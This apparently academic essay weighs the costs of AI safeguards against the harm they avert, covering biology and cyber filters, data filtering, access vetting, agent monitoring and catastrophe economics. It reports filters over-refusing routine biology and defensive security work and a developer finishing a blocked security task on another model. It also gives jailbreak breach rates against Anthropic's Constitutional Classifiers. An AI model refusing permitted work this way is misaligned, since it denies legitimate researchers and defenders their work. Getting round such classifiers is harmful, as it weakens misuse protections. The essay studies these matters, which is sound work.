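Revenue that moves to a rival is not by itself a social cost. Suppose a filter annoys a customer, who moves a $1,000-a-year subscription to another company. The rival gains the $1,000 a year that the developer loses. If the customer spends $50 worth of time switching and finds the new model worth $100 a year less, society loses $150 in the first year. Any difference in what the two models cost to run would also count.

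A developer's lost sales can also understate the cost of safeguards. A biologist who pays $240 a year for a model might abandon a project worth thousands of dollars because the model refuses to help, while a user who gets an answer by rephrasing the question loses a minute. Counting refusals is therefore only a starting point, because K should measure the value each user loses.

KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for security flaws in their own project. The tool found one that a single line could fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The loss to society in this case was the interruption, plus any flaws GLM 5.3 missed that Claude would have found.

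### When attackers switch too

Legitimate users who switch models make a safeguard cheaper, but attackers who switch make it less effective. A simple way to account for this is:

```
e = share blocked × (1 − share who switch × help they still get)

With 90% blocked, half switching, and 80% as much help:
e = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54
```

In this invented example, a developer who ignored switching would put e at 0.9 instead of 0.54. The correct trigger is therefore two-thirds higher.

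How much help attackers still get depends on how far behind the alternatives are. The news site The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If harm doubles every six months and every blocked attacker switches to the best open model:

```
Four months behind:   2^(−4/6) = 63% of the harm remains
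Seven months behind:  2^(−7/6) = 45% of the harm remains
```

Even a perfect filter would then remove only 37% to 55% of the harm. A developer could instead account for open models when estimating H, by counting only the harm its model adds beyond what those models already make possible. It should make only one of these corrections, because making both would discount the same attackers twice.

### Filters for biological requests

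The best measurements are of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that screen requests and answers for help with CBRN weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a computing overhead of 23.7% for the first version. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

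*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system with much lower overhead. A very small classifier, called a linear probe, uses numbers the main model already computes while it writes, and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at about 1%.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
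|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious breach here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but its table shows a much smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have expected 3.7 breaches, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reduction in computation is much too large to be due to chance.

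Breach rates don't translate directly into e. The tester who found the one breach took 30 hours, and nobody knows how many real attackers would persist that long. Those who did might also get less useful help, since two attacks of a kind that could evade the older system cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find ways to defeat the two-stage system across all the test questions. A filter may therefore remove most of the risk from amateurs but much less of the risk from a well-funded team.

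### Who bears the refusals

Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of requests, most of the refusals may fall on a small group of users. In a million requests, the filter would refuse 500. If biologists sent 10,000 of those requests and received all the refusals, the filter would refuse 5% of their requests. A biologist whose project took 20 requests would then have a 64% chance of at least one refusal, if each request carried the same independent risk.

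In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One of the fictional tasks asks for help producing a protein that an attached file shows to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

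Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters before the model processed the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%. The filters seem to react to suspicious words, so they burden legitimate researchers without removing much of this risk. The test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because its routine tasks often contain such words and its hazardous tasks were written to avoid them.

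In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks at three levels of biological risk. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To see whether models refused the right requests, the team subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless tasks from its rate on potentially dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 65% smaller than for earlier versions. It refused more harmless tasks, with no measured improvement in catching dangerous ones.

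*BioTIER* (2026), which compares 52 models, concludes that developers can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more harmless biology requests. A developer's estimate of K/e therefore applies only to its current filter, and a better filter could lower the trigger.

There is still no published estimate of what biology safeguards cost per dollar of harm averted. Nobody has put a total value on the refused research or measured what share of real attacks the filters would stop. But a rough calculation suggests that filters are worth their cost at the danger level Righetti proposed as a threshold, where AI adds about $100 billion a year in expected harm. Removing 1% of that harm would avert $1 billion a year. If filters added 1% to the cost of running the models, the added computing would reach $1 billion only for a developer that spent $100 billion a year running them. The refused research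 could easily cost more than the computing, so its value matters most for deciding how strict the filters should be.

### Removing knowledge during training

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before it trains a model. Filtering the data adds no computation to each later request. The main drawback is probably that legitimate researchers lose access to the removed knowledge along with everyone else.

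Filtering pretraining data is most useful for open-weight models, because users can remove their ordinary safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that methods applied after training typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge deeply, and suggested data filtering as a key part of managing open-weight risk. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, attackers needed orders of magnitude more computing power to undo filtering. Nobody had tested the durability of filtering in biological models, so the team trained protein models of several sizes on filtered data and measured how hard it was to restore the missing ability.

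Another technique concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer can delete that part before releasing the model to the public and keep a full version for trusted users. This could considerably reduce the burden on legitimate researchers, though the developer would have to check who they are and protect the full version from theft.

### What cyber safeguards cost defenders

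Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, so filters are more likely to block legitimate work in cybersecurity than in most fields. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

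Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed that statement from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the study shows why a filter's average refusal rate is a poor guide to how much it hinders legitimate work.

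Current programmes try to reduce this burden by checking who the user is. Anthropic lets all users review code, patch known problems and find flaws in their own source code, but its filters may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an attack works. The developer in KIberblick's account was looking for flaws in their own project, so the filters seem to stop some work that Anthropic means to allow. Anthropic doesn't offer its vetted access tiers on the free plan, so an unpaid volunteer who maintains widely used software would need a paid account to use them.

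In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. For its most capable tools, it asks applicants for additional identification and details of their work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

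The checks are probably cheap. If 10,000 professionals each spend three hours applying and their time is worth $100 an hour, the cost is $3 million. Shutting defenders out could cost far more. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October. If finding each flaw early is worth $10,000, finding them all early is worth about $1.3 billion. The $10,000 is invented, but the comparison suggests that developers should worry less about the cost of applying than about defenders who never apply or wait too long for approval.

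### Moonshot's attempt to make an open model safer

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provides a rare comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. It removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning exercises. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

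A fall of 9.5 points could mean quite different things for expected harm. If harm is proportional to the score, the safeguard removes about 10% of it. If an attack requires five successful exploits in a row, the effect is much larger:

```
Without the safeguard:  0.905^5 = 61% success
With the safeguard:     0.81^5  = 35% success
Reduction:              1 − 35/61 = 43%
```

Either way, the model became much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the safeguard, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The safeguard prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

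Users might also be able to train the missing skills back in. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, filtering the later data could not have removed what the base model had already learned, and the protection may be less durable than if the data had been filtered from the start.

Moonshot reports that the model kept its general coding ability, which would limit the cost. But organisations that use the model to check their own software also lose some hacking ability, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organisations do such checks. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The cost of such a delay is the difference in value between the new model and the best one people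 can use while they wait.

### Risk removed at each release step

Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimates make it possible to calculate how much harm each tightening of access would avert. Subtracting their figures for successive release conditions gives, in billions of dollars a year:

| Change in release condition | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
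| Open weights to public interface | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public interface to safety filters | 5.7 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| Safety filters to vetted users only | 7.8 | 39.0 | 78.1 |
| Vetted users to internal use only | under 0.1 | about 0.3 | about 0.6 |

At λ = 1, each figure is also the step's break-even cost per year. With the central baseline of $500 billion, adding filters is worthwhile if it costs society less than $28.6 billion a year, and then moving to vetted access is worthwhile if it costs less than an additional $39 billion a year. At λ = 0.5, those limits halve to $14.3 billion and $19.5 billion.

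Cyber has these estimates of risk removed but no measured cost, so it also lacks a cost-per-risk figure. The cost limits are easier to judge per person affected. If the filters hinder 5 million security workers, their benefits exceed their cost as long as each worker loses less than $5,720 worth of work a year, or $1,140 at the low baseline. Keeping losses below these limits seems achievable if most legitimate requests get through.

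Limiting the whole model to vetted users is harder to justify. If 200 million people would lose access, the restriction is worthwhile only when each loses less than $195 a year in value, or $39 at the low baseline. Someone who pays $20 a month presumably values the model at $240 a year or more, although a user with a good alternative would lose less than that.

Developers can keep the model public, restrict only its cyber functions, and restore those functions for vetted defenders. This costs much less than excluding the public. But the public version still depends on its filter, so the remaining harm would be closer to the $39.3 billion estimated for filtered access than to the $0.32 billion for vetted access.

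The split of averted harm between the two middle steps, filtering and vetting users, depends on a guess about how well filters work. Anterola and colleagues assume that filters leave 60% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 45% from the most capable states. Under these assumptions, filters remove about 42% of the total harm. If filters left only 20% of the harm, adding them would avert $54.3 billion a year, and limiting access to vetted users would avert only another $13.3 billion. Improving filters therefore weakens the case for vetting.

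The team also shows what someone would have to measure to replace the guesses. Exposure (s), the harm under a release condition relative to an unfiltered public interface, is:

```
s = access × ability retained × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Exposure needed to bring harm down to $1 billion:
1 / 67.9 = 1.5%
```

If leakage were zero, four barriers that each let through 35% would be enough, because 0.35^4 is 1.5%. But leakage of 2%, through stolen accounts or stolen weights, would exceed the target even if the four barriers worked perfectly.

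None of these figures account for attackers switching to another model. If all attackers switched and could still cause half as much harm, the value of adding filters would fall from $28.6 billion to $14.3 billion a year.

### Slower research and tighter security

Safeguards against loss of control and runaway AI research apply mostly inside a company. They include monitoring AI agents, reviewing their work, and protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI's new monitoring has a reported overhead of about 20%, which gives some idea of the computing cost. If it covered $10 billion of computing a year, it would cost about $2 billion, twenty times as much as a filter with a 1% overhead on the same amount.

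Slower research is harder to price because the cost accumulates. Suppose each year of progress makes AI worth another $100 billion a year to society, and safeguards slow progress by 5%:

```
Behind after one year:   0.05 years
Average loss in year 1:  0.025 × 100 = $2.5 billion
Average loss in year 2:  0.075 × 100 = $7.5 billion
Average loss in year 3:  0.125 × 100 = $12.5 billion
```

K is constant in the trigger formula, so the formula would have to be adjusted for this growth. If only one company slows down and its customers can switch to equally good models from rivals, most of what it loses is market share rather than social cost. But then the slowdown does little to reduce the risk from the whole industry.

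Slower research can also be a benefit in itself. If the danger is that AI progress outruns people's ability to control it, an extra month gives them more time to prepare, but it also delays new medicines and other useful products. A careful estimate would include the delay to these products in K and the reduced danger in the harm averted.

Stronger security for model weights costs money for equipment and guards and takes up researchers' time. If 2,000 researchers each lost 2% of their working time to access controls, and a year of their work was worth $1 million, the lost time would cost $40 million a year. To calculate how much risk the controls remove, the company would need to know how likely a theft is with and without them and how much harm it would cause. The controls also protect against misuse of a stolen model, so counting their full cost as a cost of reducing autonomy risk would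 make autonomy safeguards look too expensive.

Of the three domains, autonomy is the furthest from having a cost-per-risk figure. Developers can measure computing overhead and staff time, but they have no accepted estimate of H or e.

### How the errors combine

The cost per dollar of harm averted is K/(eH), so errors in the estimates of cost (K), effectiveness (e) and harm (H) all affect it. Suppose a developer's estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, its estimate of cost by a factor of 3, and its estimate of effectiveness by a factor of 2. A factor of 10 is reasonable for harm, given the ranges for cyber and biology. The Moonshot test gives some support for a factor of 2 in effectiveness, since 10% is about half of 21% and 43% is about double. The factor of 3 for cost is an assumption.

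Multiplying all three gives 60, but that would require every error to be large and to push the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow lognormal curves, their squared logarithms add up:

```
Combined factor = exp( √( (ln 10)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)² ) )
                = exp( √( 5.30 + 1.21 + 0.48 ) )
                = exp( 2.64 )
                = 14
```

If the three factors describe 90% intervals, the result also describes a 90% interval. An estimate of 10 cents per dollar of harm averted would then range from 0.7 cents to $1.40. The developer could still be about 92% confident that the safeguard costs less than the harm it averts.

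Uncertainty about harm accounts for about three-quarters of the combined uncertainty, measured by the squared logarithms. Knowing cost and effectiveness perfectly would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 14 to a factor of 10, while narrowing the harm estimate from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce it to a factor of 5.5. A developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost should therefore usually spend additional research money on estimating harm. The trigger K/(λe) is a partial exception because it doesn't contain H and is uncertain only by a factor of 3.7, but the developer still needs an estimate of harm to tell when a model has reached the trigger.

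The errors may not be independent. A stricter filter tends to refuse more legitimate work and stop more attacks, so if a developer misjudges how strict its filter is, the errors in K and e partly cancel. Attackers who are more skilled than expected would raise H and lower e, so those errors also partly cancel in the product eH. But a developer that doesn't realise attackers can switch to a good open model may overestimate both the harm its own model adds and the share its filter removes, and those errors would compound.

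Comparing two domains is harder than judging one, because both estimates can be wrong. If their errors are independent, the ratio between the two costs is uncertain by a factor of about 42. In the invented example with three domains, averting a dollar of harm at a common trigger costs 19 times as much in cyber as in biology. A developer that found such a large difference would still be right about which domain was cheaper roughly 90% of the time. For cyber and autonomy, where the costs differ by a factor of 2.4, it would be right only about 65% of the time.

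## Shared safeguards, linked risks and very large losses

The equal-cost rule can go wrong even if a company measures every cost and risk correctly, because the rule assumes that each domain has its own safeguards, that risks in different domains are independent, that additional safeguards bring diminishing returns, and that losses count in proportion to their size.

### Safeguards that protect several domains

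Securing model weights protects against both misuse of a stolen model and loss of control. Suppose it costs $300 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected harm in each of the three domains.

```
Judged by domain:  300 / 200                = $1.50 per dollar averted
Judged once:       300 / (200 + 200 + 200)  = $0.50 per dollar averted
```

If three teams each judged the measure for their own domain at λ = 1, all three would reject it, and society would lose $300 million a year. The company has to add up the benefits before it divides:

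```
Start the safeguard when   e₁H₁ + e₂H₂ + e₃H₃ = K/λ
```

If the security removes 20% of harm in every domain, it becomes worthwhile at λ = 1 once total harm reaches $1.5 billion. That total could be $500 million in each of three domains or $1.5 billion in one, so the condition can't be stated as a threshold for a single domain.

Charging $100 million to each domain gives the right answer here only because the benefits are equal. If the same measure averted $400 million of harm in cyber, $150 million in biology and $50 million in autonomy, the autonomy team would seem to pay $2 per dollar of harm averted, even though dropping autonomy from the scheme would save nothing.

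A shared safeguard also leaves less harm for other safeguards to remove. The biological filter in the earlier example cost $20 million a year, removed 70% of harm and had a trigger of $57 million at λ = 0.5. If weight security already removes 30% of biological harm, the filter removes only 49% of the original harm, and its trigger rises to $82 million.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, handle joint protection similarly, treating the harms that one policy would prevent as a single catastrophe. At their rough rate of 4% a year each for nuclear and biological terrorism, a policy that prevented a quarter of the nuclear attacks and half of the biological ones would avert a combined catastrophe with a rate of 3% a year.

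The equal-harm rule fails here too. If the limit is $1 billion per domain and expected harm is $900 million in each of the three domains, none reaches its threshold. The company therefore wouldn't adopt the $300 million measure that cuts harm by 20% in every domain, even though it would avert $540 million.

### Faster research makes other risks worse

Because automated AI research brings forward harm in cyber and biology, safeguards that slow or control it avert some harm outside their own domain, and the company should credit them with it:

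```
Own harm only:      e_A × H_A                       = K_A/λ
With linked risks:  e_A × H_A + ΔH_bio + ΔH_cyber   = K_A/λ
```

Here ΔH is the amount by which the autonomy safeguards reduce expected harm in another domain. The same correction applies to spending. The last dollar spent on autonomy should avert 1/λ of harm across all domains combined, rather than within autonomy alone.

In the invented example with three domains, the autonomy package cost $200 million a year and removed 40% of the harm in its domain. Its trigger at λ = 0.5 was $1 billion, so it had to avert $400 million of harm. If it also averts $150 million of cyber harm and $50 million of biological harm, it has to avert only $200 million within autonomy, and the trigger falls to $500 million. If it averted $400 million of harm in the other two domains, it would be worth starting even if autonomy caused no harm.

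The links can also be harmful. Slower research delays better tools for defenders. If this delay added $100 million more cyber harm than the safeguards averted, the autonomy trigger would rise to $1.25 billion. A company that counts only favourable side effects will start these safeguards too early.

Under the equal-harm rule, the company also has to count these indirect effects, but this is a little easier because it has to estimate only how much harm faster research causes in other domains, not how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent. To estimate the overall risk, it must still avoid counting the same cyberattack in both the cyber and autonomy totals.

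### When half a safeguard achieves little

Guarding three of a building's four entrances may achieve very little, because a thief can use the fourth. Some AI safeguards probably work this way. Monitoring most of a company's AI agents is much less useful if a misbehaving agent can move its work to a system that nobody monitors.

Suppose that spending x million dollars in either of two domains averts x²/50 million dollars of harm, and the company has $100 million to spend:

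```
Spending         Harm averted (millions)
$50m and $50m    50 + 50   = 100
$60m and $40m    72 + 32   = 104
$100m and $0     200 + 0   = 200
```

At the even split, the last dollar spent in each domain averts $2 of harm, so marginal costs are equal. But this split averts less harm than any other way of spending the $100 million. Moving money toward either domain averts more, and putting it all into one domain averts twice as much.

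Equal marginal costs show only that the company is at a flat point, which could be a peak or the bottom of a valley. To tell which, let A(x) be the harm averted and A″ the rate at which the payoff from the next dollar changes. Moving a small amount m from one domain to the other changes the total by:

```
Change in harm averted = ½ × (A₁″ + A₂″) × m²

Here:  ½ × (1/25 + 1/25) × 10² = +4 million
```

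The even split is best only if the sum in brackets is negative, which means that returns diminish overall. With three domains, this second-order condition has to hold for every pair. Even then, it only rules out gains from small changes, so the company should also compare complete packages, including those that spend nothing in one domain.

The equal-harm rule does better here if each threshold triggers a complete package, because the rule never divides a budget at the margin. The equal-cost trigger K/(λe) avoids the problem in the same way. But if two domains reach H* together and the company can afford only one package, the equal-harm rule gives no reason to fund one fully, and a company that tries to treat both domains alike may end up with two incomplete packages.

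### Catastrophes that compete for money

The analysis so far counts a dollar the same no matter how much society has already spent or lost. That is reasonable for a $50 million filter but not for a disaster that would halve what everyone can consume. Martin and Pindyck show that society can't judge such disasters one at a time.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Welfare falls faster as people get poorer:

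```
Welfare = −1/(consumption today) − 1/(consumption later)

Avert neither:  −1/1      − 1/0.25     = −5.00
Avert one:      −1/0.65   − 1/0.325    = −4.62
Avert both:     −1/0.4225 − 1/0.4225   = −4.73
```

Averting either catastrophe passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. A society facing both would give up 40% of consumption to avert either one, and doing so costs only 35%. But averting both is worse than averting one. Once society has averted the first, the future is less poor, so averting the second is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs.

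Choosing the best project first and then adding others doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth 1/2 of consumption and costs 1/3, while averting each of the other two is worth 3/8 and costs 1/5. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better, but averting only the second and third is best.

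Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real threats, using figures they call speculative. Each threat is worth averting on its own. They find that society should avert five of the seven if halving someone's consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable to them, and four if it makes a dollar sixteen times as valuable. In the second case, averting bioterrorism would cost 3% of consumption and be worth 7.9% on its own, but society should leave it out because adding it to the four chosen projects would raise the benefit side of their formula by about 6% and the cost side by 10%.

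A version of the equal-cost rule still holds when society can choose how far to reduce each risk and each further reduction costs more than the last. The ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost should then be the same for every catastrophe society partly averts. But benefit and cost must both be measured in units of welfare, and the common cutoff depends on what else society is averting, so a company can't choose λ once and apply it to projects of any size.

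This matters little for today's safeguards. The three packages in the invented example cost $850 million a year, less than 0.005% of American consumption. It would matter more for a worldwide pause that cost several percent of consumption, or for a long list of smaller measures. Under the milder assumption about poverty, Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should avert only about 17 of many small catastrophes if averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%.

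The equal-harm rule also fails to account for what society has already spent on other domains, because it compares each domain only with its own limit.

### Extreme losses

Expected harm also depends on how far into the extremes an analyst looks. In this invented example, a model adds a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion, and a loss ten times as large is about a third as likely:

| Largest loss the analyst counts | Yearly chance of a larger loss | Expected harm |
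|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $90 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | $306 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $990 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.003% | $3.15 billion |

With H* at $1 billion, this model is below the limit if the analyst counts losses only up to $10 trillion, but three times over it if the count goes up to $100 trillion. The result depends on losses between those two figures, which nobody has observed.

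Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people have to infer the chance of an extreme event from limited experience. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people don't know exactly how wide it is, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. As outcomes get worse, their probability then shrinks more slowly than the damage to welfare grows. In Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite unless something limits how bad the outcome can be.

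An analyst can remove the infinity by setting a limit. Weitzman did so by putting a price on the survival of civilisation, modelled on the value that regulators put on a single life. If that price is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the analysis has to include losses of 99% of consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, losses of 99.9%. The result is finite but depends on a price that nobody knows how to set.

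The problem affects some domains more than others. Weitzman notes that exposure to it is limited when a risk threatens only a small part of society's wealth. Most fraud and ransomware fit that description, but an engineered pandemic or a loss of control has no obvious ceiling on its harm. A comparison between cyber and autonomy may therefore depend mainly on where the analyst cut off the autonomy estimate.

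Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs strong assumptions. Under the usual formula, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

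Nordhaus's other objection, which is directly relevant to the two rules, is that the theorem describes the size of the expected loss, while a decision depends on how much of that loss a policy can prevent. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect spending on asteroid defence, however much they add to the expected loss.

Suppose a safeguard in the example halves all losses below $1 trillion but does not reduce larger ones. It averts $153 million a year whether the analyst cuts off losses at $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Raising the cut-off increases expected harm tenfold but lowers the safeguard's effectiveness from 50% to 5%, so their product stays the same. The equal-cost rule does better here because it uses that product, eH, while the equal-harm rule uses H alone. The equal-cost rule loses this advantage if the safeguard also prevents the extreme losses.

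Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested whether Weitzman's argument applies to climate change. They ran three climate models 100,000 times each and measured how quickly the chance of extreme damage estimates fell as the estimates grew. It fell fast enough for the average to be finite in two models, but not in the third when the distant future was given nearly as much weight as the present. They also examined 2,786 published estimates of climate damage per ton of carbon and could not rule the theorem out.

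Anthoff and Tol cite two papers in which the result disappears once people in the model can respond, by cutting emissions in one and by changing how much they save and invest in the other. This supports Nordhaus's point that the choice of policies matters. But if three established climate models disagree about the extremes, estimates of AI catastrophe are unlikely to provide a clear cutoff for which losses to count.

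### Limits that fall with the square of the death toll

Some regulators want a single accident that kills 1,000 people to count for more than 1,000 accidents that each kill one. Dutch rules for nuclear reactors do this by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. If the limit for ten deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, the rest follow:

| Deaths | Highest yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
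|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

Engineers plot such limits as a line on a graph of accident size against probability. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines the line by its slope and the limit for a single death. A steeper slope favours designs that can't cause very large accidents. *Societal risk criteria*, from the testing company TÜV, describes the Dutch line as so restrictive that it may not be worth having.

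Both rules can include this aversion by replacing expected deaths with probability times deaths squared. The effect can be enormous. Suppose cyberattacks cause ten separate deaths a year, and a biological risk has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. Both have ten expected deaths a year:

```
Cyber:    10 × 1²                  = 10
Biology:  0.00001 × 1,000,000²     = 10,000,000
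```

Under the equal-harm rule, biological safeguards would start far earlier than before. Under the equal-cost rule, a company willing to spend $10 million to prevent one expected death from cyberattacks would spend up to $10 trillion to prevent one expected death from this biological risk. A formula for accidents around a reactor gives absurd results when applied to global disasters.

A safeguard's effectiveness also has to be measured with the new weights. Suppose half of expected deaths come from attacks that kill 100 people and half from attacks that kill 10,000, and a filter stops 90% of the small attacks but only 10% of the large ones. The filter removes 50% of expected deaths, but only 11% of expected harm if the harm of each attack is the square of its deaths.

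It isn't clear that the public wants this much aversion. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) note in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* that people often regard one airliner crash as worse than the same number of deaths in traffic, but surveys suggest they don't support paying more per life to prevent catastrophes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't give extra weight to catastrophes either.

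Aversion to catastrophes can also conflict with sharing risk equally, according to a result that Adler and colleagues attribute to Ralph Keeney. Suppose a policy must either expose one person to certain death or expose two people to independent 50% risks. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both people die.

The welfare formula in Martin and Pindyck's first example is a milder alternative. A dollar lost in a disaster that destroys 1% of consumption counts for $1.01, in one that destroys half it counts for $2, and in one that destroys 90% it counts for $10. Deaths first have to be converted into an equivalent loss of consumption, and Martin and Pindyck treat the death of 1% of the population as at least as bad as a 5% fall in consumption. The formula gives extra weight to disasters that would leave society much poorer,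 but it doesn't count each death in a 1,000-death accident as a thousand times worse than a single fatality.

The equal-harm rule accommodates aversion to very large losses more easily. A regulator can apply one limit line to every domain without putting a price on anything. Koessler and colleagues observe that other industries more often set limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as one expected value. The equal-cost rule needs a new λ for a unit of harm that has no familiar price.

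### Spending when extinction is at stake

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values reducing extinction risk by the lives it would save among people alive today, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000, which is more than a year of GDP per person.

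If H already counts each expected death at $10 million, this approach implies λ = 1 for modest spending, so a dollar of harm still counts as a dollar even when the total harm is enormous. In a country of 340 million people, a 1% extinction risk spread over ten years comes to about $3.4 trillion of expected harm a year. Safeguards costing $10 billion a year would be worthwhile if they removed 0.3% of that harm.

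Very large spending lowers λ because people become poorer and value each remaining dollar more. In Jones's model, giving up 15.8% of income makes the next dollar 1.41 times as valuable, so λ falls to about 0.7.

That 15.8% is also Jones's main estimate of the share of GDP to spend each year for a decade. It assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, and it was zero in 33% of them.

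These percentages look much too high for Jones's own assumptions. Jones values the part of the risk that spending could eliminate at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit of 30 cents per dollar spent. The model's positive spending result seems to come from comparing a ten-year budget with a value of life expressed in single years. Jones's test for whether to spend anything multiplies the benefit by ten for this reason and gets 3, where anything above 1 justifies spending. Without that factor, the result is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero.

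The value-of-life argument still holds after this correction, but effectiveness matters more. Under Jones's assumptions, the first dollar spent averts about 42 cents of harm. At a 5% risk, it would avert about $2.10. That risk is near the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Counting one future generation as Jones does triples the value at stake, so the first dollar would avert about $1.25 even at a 1% risk. A company could include future people by tripling H or by setting λ = 3, but doing both would double-count them.

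Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risk. They warn against basing policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The equal-harm rule doesn't avoid these difficulties. In a country of 340 million, with each life valued at $10 million, a limit of $1 billion a year corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in 3.4 million a year. Developers have no test that could detect when a model reached that level. The equal-cost trigger can be just as low: the autonomy package from the invented example should start at 1 in 6.8 million if λ = 1. But the equal-cost rule at least takes into account whether the safeguards work, and if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 1%, whether they work matters more than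 the exact size of the risk.

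## Fairness and verification arguments for each rule

In the invented example with three domains, switching from equal harm to equal marginal cost saved $304 million. It also reduced biological harm by $505 million and increased cyber harm by the same amount, possibly for different people. Someone who thinks fairness means equal levels of risk will object to that exchange. The economist W. Kip Viscusi would be more likely to defend it, because he thinks fairness means paying the same price to reduce a risk wherever it arises.

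### Equal prices for reducing risk

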